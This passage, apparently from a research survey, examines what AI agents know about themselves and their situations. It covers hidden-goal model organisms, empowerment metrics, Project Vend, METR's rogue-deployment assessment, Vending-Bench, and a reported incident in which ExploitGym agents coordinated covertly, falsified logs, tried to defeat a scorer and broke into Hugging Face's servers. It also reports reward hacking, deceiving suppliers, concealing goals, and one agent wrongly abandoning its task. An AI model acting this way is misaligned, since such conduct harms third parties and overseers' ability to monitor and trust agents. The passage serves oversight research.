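Four teams who knew nothing about the training tried to discover what was wrong with the model. Three had its parameters and a sample of its training data, and all three succeeded by finding the invented documents. One researcher on the fastest team needed 90 minutes. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed after more than 70 hours of work. Its one good clue was that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. The model would have listed all 52 errors if the team had asked about the fictional Oxford study that described them.

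In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and questioned the model at each stage. Before they trained it to hide its goal, an automated interviewer could get it to explain what it was doing. After that training, it almost never confessed, but it exploited the errors as often as before, so its behaviour still showed the same goal.

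The later version's answers are hard to interpret because training the model not to confess could have taught it to hide what it knows or could have damaged that knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature, a recurring pattern of activation, that appeared both when the later version exploited an error and when it read the invented documents. So the model still connected its behaviour with those documents in some way. But the feature also responded to chemistry and technology, which makes it weak evidence that the model knew its goal.

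The earlier version's honest answers are open to the objection about learning from text. When the interviewer asked why it had given a probability as odds, the model replied that many AI models do this and cited the Oxford study. Its training documents explained why AI systems behave this way, and it applied that explanation to its own case, so it could give this correct answer without examining itself.

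In the study by Marks and colleagues, the model learned both its goal and how to describe that goal from the same documents. Leaving out the documents would avoid this problem, but when the researchers did so, the model was much less likely to exploit errors it had not practised exploiting. Planted habits avoid the problem because the model reads no descriptions of them, and injected concepts avoid it because the researcher chooses them at random after training.

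Developers could also try to make models more willing to answer. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training a model to report its own objectives. Such training might reveal goals the model already knows, but it would not reveal a habit the model has no information about.

### Consistent errors and random ones

A stable goal is easier to report than behaviour that changes from one run to the next. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether capable models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong goal or because they err at random. The first kind of failure may be competent and cause lasting harm, whereas the second is more like an industrial accident.

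They divided errors into bias, which is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from that average. For a number, the average squared error is

error = bias² + variance

and they call the share that comes from variance the model's error-incoherence. Suppose the right price for a product is $10 and four agents each set it in four separate runs.

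| Agent | Prices set | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $13, $13, $13, $13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| B | $7, $13, $7, $13 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| C | $11, $15, $11, $15 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| D | $9, $13, $9, $13 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

Agent A always overcharges, as if it had the wrong goal. Agent B is right on average but unreliable. If D is a newer version of C, the model has become much more accurate but also more incoherent, because its bias fell while its variance stayed the same. A model can therefore become more incoherent without behaving more erratically.

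Hägele and colleagues applied this to science questions, general knowledge, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. They used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. (For multiple-choice questions they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.)

In every setting, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers separated the effect of length from that of difficulty by splitting the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was substantially more incoherent, although its accuracy was similar.

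When models were told to reason for longer, incoherence fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4. More reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily make a model erratic, and it could help. An unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model has already gone wrong.

Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on all kinds of question. Their remaining errors became more coherent on easy questions and tended to become less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

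Averaging E attempts reduces variance to 1/E of its original value and leaves bias unchanged. If agent D averaged four prices, its variance would fall from 4 to 1 and its total error from 5 to 2. But once an agent has signed a contract, it can't average that decision with further attempts.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems on complex tasks are more likely to fail inconsistently than to pursue a wrong goal steadily. They caution that the developers had probably rewarded the right thing in the tasks they studied, which limits this conclusion considerably. If training rewards the wrong thing, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, because a capable model will learn the wrong target accurately. The model that put chocolate in recipes is an example.

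The method also measures outcomes, which are only loosely related to goals. An agent trying to break into a server might use a different technique in each run and fail in a different way. Its errors would look random even though its goal never changed. Conversely, a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question makes a consistent error but has no hidden purpose.

An agent whose behaviour varies a lot can describe itself accurately only by giving probabilities. Agent D, for example, should predict that it will charge $9 half the time and $13 the other half. Models can learn to do this for very simple behaviour. After Binder and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers, the average gap between the frequencies it predicted for a letter and the real ones fell from 23.0 to 8.7 points. Training one model to predict another left the gap at 21.3. An agent running a shop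 would have to make such forecasts about weeks of its own decisions, but the models in that study could not reliably predict even the length of their next reply.

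## What changes when an agent gains tools, partners and time

Developers can give an agent new tools, let it work with other agents or leave it running for longer, all without changing its model. Each of these changes lets the agent do more and find out more about its situation, but also gives it more to misjudge.

### Empowerment as a measure of reach

Since 2005, researchers have measured an agent's power over its surroundings as empowerment, the amount of information its actions can carry about what happens later. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, adapted the measure to agents that act through text. They define effective empowerment as the average of

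log₂ [ P(s* | s, a) / P(s* | s) ]

Here s is the current state, a is the action the agent takes and s* is a state it reaches later. The numerator is the probability of reaching s* after that action. The denominator is the probability of reaching s* when only the current state is known. If the two are equal, the action made no difference and the logarithm is zero. The later state can be any number of steps ahead, though nearer ones carry more weight.

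Suppose a robot is in a lift with four buttons, one for each floor, and presses each button equally often. If the lift always goes to the chosen floor, knowing which button the robot pressed raises the probability of that floor from 1/4 to 1, so the robot's effective empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the lift goes to the chosen floor only 70% of the time, and to each of the other three 10% of the time, effective empowerment falls to 0.64 bits. If the lift ignores the buttons, effective empowerment is zero.

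The original definition uses the highest score that any way of acting could achieve, so it depends on the lift and its buttons, not on what the robot does with them. This is close to the part of reach that concerns what an agent can change. Effective empowerment measures how much of its reach an agent uses, so it also depends on what the robot does. A robot that always presses the same button scores zero, even in a perfect lift.

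The same state can be described in many ways in text, so counting states is impractical. Song and colleagues instead trained a neural network to estimate empowerment from records of agents' sessions. In two puzzles small enough to calculate empowerment exactly, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the true values.

They then compared agents built mostly on models from 2024 and early 2025. When the agents reasoned before each move, their empowerment rose from 0.01 to 0.19 bits in a box-pushing puzzle and from 0.09 to 0.29 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves disks between three rods. Seeing its last three steps raised an agent's empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Larger Qwen 2.5 models had more empowerment than smaller ones, but the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models showed no clear trend with size. As the puzzles became more complex,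 the agents used a smaller share of the influence available to them.

Gaining access also raises an agent's empowerment. In one test, the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could manage a simulated online shop. GPT-4o logged in on 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step, and failed when it had no memory. Typing valid login details had an average empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The negative figure comes from the estimation method. Logging in let GPT-4o do much more in the shop without any change to the model itself.

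### Influence without understanding

Empowerment doesn't measure whether an agent knows what its actions will do. A robot that presses a lift's buttons at random, with no idea where each one leads, still scores 2 bits for a single press, because an observer who knows the lift can tell from the button where the robot will end up. A robot that knows the lift perfectly but always needs the third floor would score zero.

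Looking several steps ahead helps with the first case, because later random presses erase the effect of earlier ones. Song and colleagues deal with the second by giving agents many different goals, so that a competent agent has reasons to act differently from one goal to another. But neither remedy makes empowerment a measure of what an agent believes.

Some of their results show the difference. On three of four simulated websites, agents with more empowerment also did better at their tasks, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site, there was no such relation, perhaps because the agents could reach the right pages but reasoned badly about the prices. On a copy of the discussion site Reddit, a Qwen model had high empowerment because it was influencing which pages it saw, but it did poorly at its tasks. In 40% of its sessions, it had left the copy and gone to the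 wrong pages, on real websites that included the real Reddit.

The relation between size and empowerment reversed, with smaller models scoring higher, in one test of customer service for a shop where the agents completed only 3% to 7% of tasks. The smaller models invented a variety of nonexistent commands, which produced a variety of error messages. The method counted this as influence because the error depended on the command.

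Song and colleagues also point out that empowerment leaves out an agent's influence on what other agents believe and decide. For an agent with many partners, that can be most of its influence.

### More evidence, and more facts to get right

Tools, partners and time can make an agent's beliefs more accurate. An agent that can run a program doesn't have to guess whether it works, and one with a web browser can look up a supplier's price. With more time, an agent can wait for the result of one attempt before making the next. A partner may notice something it missed.

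But new tools also put an agent in settings where it has had less practice. In their review of agent research, Zhu and Cai found stronger evidence that agents can act in new ways than that they can complete tasks robustly or recover from errors. They also distinguish succeeding once from succeeding every time, because a system that sometimes completes a customer-service task can be unreliable over repeated trials.

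Longer tasks usually involve longer chains of inference. If a plan depends on eight separate conclusions, each 90% likely to be right, the chance that all eight are right is 43%. If the agent checks each conclusion and corrects half of its errors, the chance rises to 66%. So extra time improves an agent's judgement only if the agent spends enough of it checking.

The value of partners depends on where their beliefs come from. Suppose three agents each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If all three reach the same answer independently, it is 93% likely to be right. If two copied the first, the chance is still 70%, but an agent that mistakes the copies for independent opinions will be far too confident. Agents running on the same model can make the same mistake even without copying. Zhu and Cai cite evidence that agents debating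 a problem can drift away from it, and that some of the apparent benefit of teams may come from the extra computation they use.

### A month of running a shop

In the first phase of Anthropic's Project Vend, the agent Claudius ran a real shop for about a month. It could search the web, write to suppliers, change prices, keep notes and talk to customers. Searching helped it find facts about the outside world. When someone asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, for example, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products.

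Claudius made much less use of what its customers told it. One offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Another pointed out that it was charging $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where staff could take the same drink for free, but Claudius didn't change the price. It gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount even though, as one of them told it, they made up 99% of its customers. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. Buying cubes that it then sold at a loss caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth.

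Claudius had or could have looked up the facts it needed to avoid most of these errors. More tools or information would have helped only if they had also changed how it used those facts.

Claudius's belief that it was human shows that a false belief can survive correction. On 31 March 2025, when an Andon Labs employee pointed out that the "Sarah" it had cited didn't exist, Claudius threatened to find another company to restock the shop. It also claimed to have signed their contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it promised to deliver products while wearing a blazer. When employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

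Claudius stopped claiming to be a person after it realised that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting in which the security team explained that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human, but no such meeting took place. This kind of invention is a particular risk for an agent that runs for weeks, because it may later read its notes as a record of real events. Anthropic doesn't know what started the episode or how Claudius recovered.

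### A manager with the same blind spots

In the second phase, with newer models and tools, the business expanded to three cities. Anthropic had added the chief-executive agent, called Seymour Cash, to set targets and stop Claudius from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80%, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved nearly 90% of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and each one cost the shop the full price of an item. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash.

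Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, and Anthropic says it shared many of the same weaknesses. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages until morning, drifting from business into what they called "eternal transcendence". Cash once announced an infinite pipeline of sales across four continents, and Claudius congratulated it. An agent can't correct its partner's error if it makes the same error itself. Clothius, an agent that designed and sold custom merchandise, was more useful, which Anthropic attributes partly to its separate role.

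Claudius still believed what people told it when it ran on later models. During the vote on the chief-executive agent's name, an employee said that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. This was one of the steps that led it to announce that a human employee had become chief executive. When another employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius asked what was missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were.

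Anthropic counts the required checks on prices and delivery times among the most effective changes. The model upgrades may have helped too, but employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. An agent that people try to trick less often will make fewer mistakes even if its judgement stays the same. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* found new ways to get free goods when Anthropic lent them Claudius.

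### How isolated agents found one another

The shop's agents mostly lost their owner's money. In July 2026, a false belief shared by a much larger group of agents contributed to an attack on a real company, Hugging Face. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

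OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag exercises. Each task names a software flaw that an agent must exploit to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an unreleased internal model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal package store. On the evening of 8 July, one agent that had decided its task was impossible noticed traces of other agents there. It found that it could leave them short texts in the store, and it asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

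The agent that started the board apparently didn't realise how much influence it had. When the replies arrived, it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, although its own messages had shown others what to do. (Some agents had in fact been using a smaller board for several hours.)

### A check that nobody was running

Within hours, the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could calculate the flag for any task, but they believed this wasn't enough. Under their instructions, they would fail if they used anything other than the specified flaw, and they had read the research paper that describes ExploitGym. They concluded that an AI model would probably read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained another way.

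According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's version of the test ran no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had calculated. The agents' belief was reasonable at first, since both the instructions and the paper supported it. But they treated it as settled and spent days on work that depended on it.

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and told it that the scorer was "strict causal", meaning it checked how an agent had obtained its flag. The newcomer also read that its predecessor had inspected the source code of one component, and decided it didn't need to do the same. Inheriting notes saves work, but the successor also inherits any mistakes in them.

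The newcomer became one of the board's main coordinators. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments, and the agents that took them often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators chose at random, nine had received work that originated with it. Its assumption about the scorer therefore shaped the work of agents that had never dealt with it directly.

The belief also shaped how agents wrote on the board. They called themselves "poisoned" once they had seen their calculated flag, because they expected the scorer to find it in their records and disqualify them. Using the word this way meant taking that check for granted. Some agents warned new arrivals not to look at their own flags.

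### From the false belief to the attack

The agents split into large projects to defeat the check they imagined. Some tried to replace their target with an easier one, and others tried to alter the records of their actions or interfere with the scoring. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had falsified small parts of the record, apparently as tests. The investigators found no agent that had managed to erase its earlier actions.

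Several agents gave up their own tasks for these projects. One still had a large budget when others urged it to end its run early as an experiment. Because it considered itself poisoned, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That followed from its belief, but if the investigators are right about the scoring, a poisoned agent could still have passed, so it was giving up a chance to pass in order to learn about a check that didn't exist.

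The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same work. Agents hoped that its private data would include records of earlier tests or other clues to how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face passwords that someone had exposed on the internet. The next day, agents gained access to private files and then the ability to run their own programs on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, some only briefly.

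An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour.

| Reason the agent expressed | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what they might find | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were classified as motivated mainly by wanting to understand the scorer. Agents could give several reasons, and the investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely.

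Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help. The coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's servers were connected to the machines running the ExploitGym tasks, but wrote that the two were probably separate. It was right to doubt the connection, but it still had agents break further into another company's systems to look for one, and they found none.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident weren't mistaken about whether they had permission. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that considered the attack an intended part of its task, although they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. Many agents wrote that it was out of scope, and one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. In Anthropic's three incidents, by contrast, models sometimes decided that a real target was part of the exercise.

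### How partners affected each agent's choices

Other agents took the number of participants as a reason to join. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." The agreement of hundreds of agents was very weak evidence that the attack was justified, because they had not weighed the question independently. They ran on two models, shared the same notes and could see one another joining.

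Some agents also treated the board as an authority. One found that it could send email through a machine the group had broken into, and it asked the board for consent before asking a researcher for access to private data. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person into giving access, and the first agent dropped the idea. So one agent could stop another from doing harm, even though both were probably involved in the wider attack.

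The board's rules for how agents could stop each other worked less well when time was short. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied.

Only three to six agents considered reporting the activity to a human, and none reported it. Some thought it wasn't their task, while others saw no way to do it and didn't look for one. The agents also showed little concern that people might notice them. When they tried to avoid detection, it was mostly by automatic security systems that were blocking their next step.

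At least one agent then misread how people had responded. Many of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. It also had them removed from a rented machine they had been using as a base. One agent that lost access assumed the service was down for maintenance or overloaded, and decided to wait for it to recover.

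### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI chose the period they investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Because they didn't examine the rest of the incident, they can't say whether the agents' attempts to erase records succeeded after 13 July, when agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems.

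Nearly all of the roughly 1,300 available transcripts came from agents that had used the board. These agents wrote well over 95% of its messages, but they were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. The finding that more than 90% joined the attack therefore applies to agents that were already cooperating. It doesn't measure how often an agent with an impossible task would start looking for partners, or how many agents found the board and ignored it.

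Most transcripts were too long for a person to read, and many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though some of the attacking agents ran on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol invented differences between two sets of data and once left a large amount of data out of a chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. For example, when one agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine test, GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies but aren't confident they would have caught any. METR had found similar weaknesses in agents' judgement earlier in 2026.

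The evidence about what the agents believed comes largely from their reasoning text, which can misstate why a model acts. Here, their behaviour supports what the text says. Agents put days of work into defeating the check, and some gave up their own tasks to learn about it, which would make little sense if they had known there was no check.

### Beliefs the agents could test

The agents that were wrong about the scorer still answered several difficult technical questions correctly. The board's founder, for example, worked out that its task was impossible because the program discarded the output of the flawed code, so the flaw could never reveal the flag.

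| Belief | How the agents could test it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many tasks are impossible using the specified flaw | Study the program and try | Right; ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% are |
| Agents can calculate any flag | Compare a calculated flag with a real one | Right |
| The log files they can edit aren't the ones a scorer would read | No direct test | Probably right |
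| Resets follow a regular schedule | Wait for the predicted time | Wrong; other agents soon pointed out the first failed forecast |
| The scorer checks how an agent obtained its flag | Submit the calculated flag, but the run then ends | Wrong |

The resets in the table were occasional crashes after which an agent's machine, and its memory, returned to an earlier state. Agents wanted to predict them because a reset might load an easier target or remove part of their records. They first suspected that the machines were running out of memory, but abandoned this idea when agents using little memory also had resets. One agent inferred a schedule from very little data. Its forecast failed, and others quickly rejected it. A later agent made a similar mistake using the gap between two waves of resets. It persuaded others to hurry their plans, but no wave came at the time it predicted.

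Having many partners improved the agents' beliefs about resets because each agent could report what had happened to it. Partners didn't help in the same way with beliefs about the scorer, because each agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, before it could see the result. A thousand agents had no more feedback about the scorer than one, though they could keep repeating the same assumption to each other.

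The agents did look for a way round this. Some left behind a small program that would send a message to the board after their run had ended. One of these messages revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. The agents also wanted to learn whether a submission had passed, which could have exposed their mistake, but the investigators found no message that told them. (They couldn't determine how the last experiment turned out.)

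Such experiments could cause an agent to fail its task, and at least one agent weighed that risk sensibly. It was more than 90% confident that the flag it had calculated was correct. It thought a more ambitious experiment could help in less than 5% of cases and might have a risk above 20%, so it removed the program before submitting its answer.

The agents also misjudged what others could see. They tried to alter the records of their actions, but not the reasoning in which they openly discussed these plans. One agent was unsure whether its reasoning was being logged, but it was, and the investigators read it.

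If the agents had known that the scorer had no check, they could have submitted their calculated flags, and most would have had much less reason to search Hugging Face's servers. But they would still have cheated, and OpenAI might have taken their scores as evidence of skill. Wijk and colleagues couldn't test this because OpenAI had locked away the main model involved, so they couldn't run it again.

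## Open-ended tasks that no program can score

The agents behind the Hugging Face attack could have passed their test while badly misjudging how OpenAI would score it, because a program checked only the flag they submitted. Many tests of agents' beliefs avoid this problem by asking about one fact at a time, such as whether a session is real or whether a patch will work. But an agent running a business has to combine such beliefs and decide which questions matter. It might answer all of a researcher's questions well, yet never consider what would happen if its only supplier closed. Testing judgement as a whole requires a long task with no set method, and usually a person to assess the result.

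### Why plans need human graders

A program can score a task only if someone can specify success in advance. There are many good plans for entering a new market, and whether one succeeds depends partly on luck. Suppose plan A has a 60% chance of making a profit and plan B has a 20% chance. If an agent tries each plan once, A succeeds and B fails 48% of the time, B succeeds and A fails 8% of the time, and both succeed or both fail the rest of the time. So one trial of each identifies the better plan less than half the time. A grader who reads the agent's reasoning can judge the decision by what the agent knew at the time.

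Agents also find ways to satisfy a scoring program without doing the task. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to make a program run faster but disabled the clock that timed it. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts.

Human graders have weaknesses too. They may be impressed by fluent writing, or call a plan foolish because they know it failed. Organisers can reduce these errors by hiding the outcome, hiding whether a person or an agent wrote the plan, and having two people grade each plan. The usual measure of agreement between two graders is

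κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two graders who each pass 80% of plans would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 84%, κ is 0.5, which is only halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

Graders also need to see how people do on the same task with the same time and tools. Otherwise they can't tell whether a plan failed because of poor judgement or because the task was hard.

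### METR's assessment of early 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small rogue deployment, but could not make it highly robust.

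The agents' uneven abilities help explain this conclusion. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, such as rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws or making code run faster. On MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, agents recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the source code, and they can now complete tasks that would take people weeks. The agents were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of adversaries.

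METR's evidence for these findings included six benchmarks, information about how the companies used agents, and eight open-ended challenge tasks. The tasks ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. A lamp might match the colour of sunlight but not its brightness or its parallel rays, and someone has to decide how much each matters. In a hacking task, success may be easy to recognise, but a failed attempt can alert the defenders.

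METR, quoted by 80,000 Hours, explained that agents seemed much weaker where hill-climbing was difficult or risky. Hill-climbing means making many small attempts, getting quick feedback on each and building on what works. There, agents often made "critical judgment errors that competent humans would have been unlikely to make".

One test suggests that agents struggle not only to produce good plans but also to recognise them. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic collected 32 strategies for defeating the company's monitoring, half of them effective. Anthropic's best internal models did about as well as chance at telling which were effective. This makes a strong ability unlikely, but the test is too small to rule out a modest one. A model that correctly classifies two thirds of such strategies on average would still get 18 or fewer of the 32 right about one time in seven.

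80,000 Hours gives two examples from business. Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access, $5,000 and instructions to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four runs. The agent running Andon Labs' San Francisco shop ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. Its scheduling mistakes also closed the shop for three days.

METR's assessment covers only one month, so it can show a gap between two kinds of work but not whether the gap narrows as models improve. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies and let them remove non-public information about themselves.

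### Running a vending machine by email

A simulated business is a compromise, because a program can count the money without anyone specifying the right decisions. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent searches the web for products and orders them from wholesalers by email. A second agent, standing in for a human helper, stocks the machine and sets the prices. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from price, weather, day of the week and product variety.

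A run lasts up to 2,000 messages. The agent can see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can keep notes. The agent's score is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person with no knowledge of the simulation played for five hours.

| | Average score | Worst run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
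| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The worst runs usually began with the same small mistake. A wholesaler's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived. It told the helper to stock the machine, and the helper reported that the goods weren't there. The agent only had to wait a few hours, but it looked for another explanation.

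In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the system had failed and declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept appearing, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then refused to continue, writing that the business no longer existed. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before a delivery arrived, and accused the supplier of taking its money. It sent legal threats whose deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second.

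Agents rarely recovered from such mistakes, but a few did. Gemini 2.0 Flash announced that its business had failed and sold nothing for hundreds of messages. Then it noticed that an email about its delivery was dated after its attempt to stock the machine, worked out what had happened, and began selling again.

Running out of memory doesn't explain these failures. If it did, sales should have stopped around when each model's 30,000-token memory filled up, but the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17 across nine models. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full. The agents failed because they acted on a belief without checking it, though they could easily have done so.

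### The newest scores

Andon Labs later replaced the test with a harder version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent now runs the machine for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the agent's final bank balance. The figures below come from the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

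| Model | Average final balance |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |

The best score has roughly doubled in 2026. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, then the leader, earned just over $8,000. But newer models don't always earn more, since Opus 5.5 made less than both Opus 5 and Opus 4.7. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra earned. The estimate is based on what the simulation allows, and nobody has shown that a person would find the strategy.

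An even newer model recognised the test but still ranked low. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, says that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th. The model remembered reading that every product in the simulation has a reference price and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It was partly right, because the test includes such difficulties on purpose. But it missed wholesale discounts by placing only small orders, and it bargained weakly.

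### Better judgement or better routine

Some of the rise in profits probably reflects more accurate beliefs. Futurism quotes Andon Labs as saying that an earlier model, GPT-5.1, trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier before settling what it was ordering, and the supplier had gone out of business. A model that avoids such losses may better understand how suppliers behave.

But profit can rise for other reasons. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A real supplier might stop deliveries or sue. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) object in *CEO-Bench* that a supplier simulated by a language model can reward promises that no real supplier would believe. An agent that profits this way has learned how the simulation works, but people may respond differently.

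A program can run a simulated business profitably by following a fixed rule, without any judgement during the run. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had agents manage 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. It compared five models with a program that sets stock levels from the past 30 days' sales, using standard inventory formulas. The program finished with 211,000 yuan. Only GPT-6.1 Sol beat it, with 309,000, and the other four models finished with between 92,000 and 148,000.

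GPT-6.1 Sol's advantage seems to have come largely from diligently keeping the machines stocked. It kept them 89% full, compared with 65% for the program, and in this simulation fuller machines attract more customers. The instructions described in general terms how demand works, so the model may not have had to discover this for itself. It chose slightly worse products than the program and set prices much further from the most profitable ones.

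The models also learned little from experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly late in the run than early on, though changes in demand may have contributed. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to ship four units of a product when only three were in stock. It corrected the order, then made the same mistake five days later.

In CEO-Bench, an agent runs a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. Customers' preferences are hidden and change over time, and competitors respond to the agent's improvements. A fixed rule earned more than any of the 16 models. It finished with $15.8 million, while the best runs of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached $12.6 million and $11.3 million. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs ended in bankruptcy. However, the researchers had tried many settings of the rule in the simulation and reported the best one, so the rule reflected knowledge that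 the models had to acquire during a run.

Chen and colleagues also measured the models' beliefs more directly by asking each model every week how much cash it would have four weeks later. In the first four weeks, Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three models that performed worse. This is stronger evidence than profit that more capable models understand their situation better, although it covers only five models.

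Success in the simulations doesn't seem to carry over easily to real markets. Opus 4.7 turned $500 into nearly $11,000 on Vending-Bench 2 but made nothing from $5,000 on the internet. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI systems think up businesses and run them in the real world. Eight of the businesses listed there, including a same-day printer of funeral programmes, had made 11 sales between them, and all were losing money. New businesses often lose money at first, and four days is a short time to earn any. But the agent in Vending-Bench also doesn't have to choose what kind of business to run, which may be the hardest decision.

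### Explaining the gap

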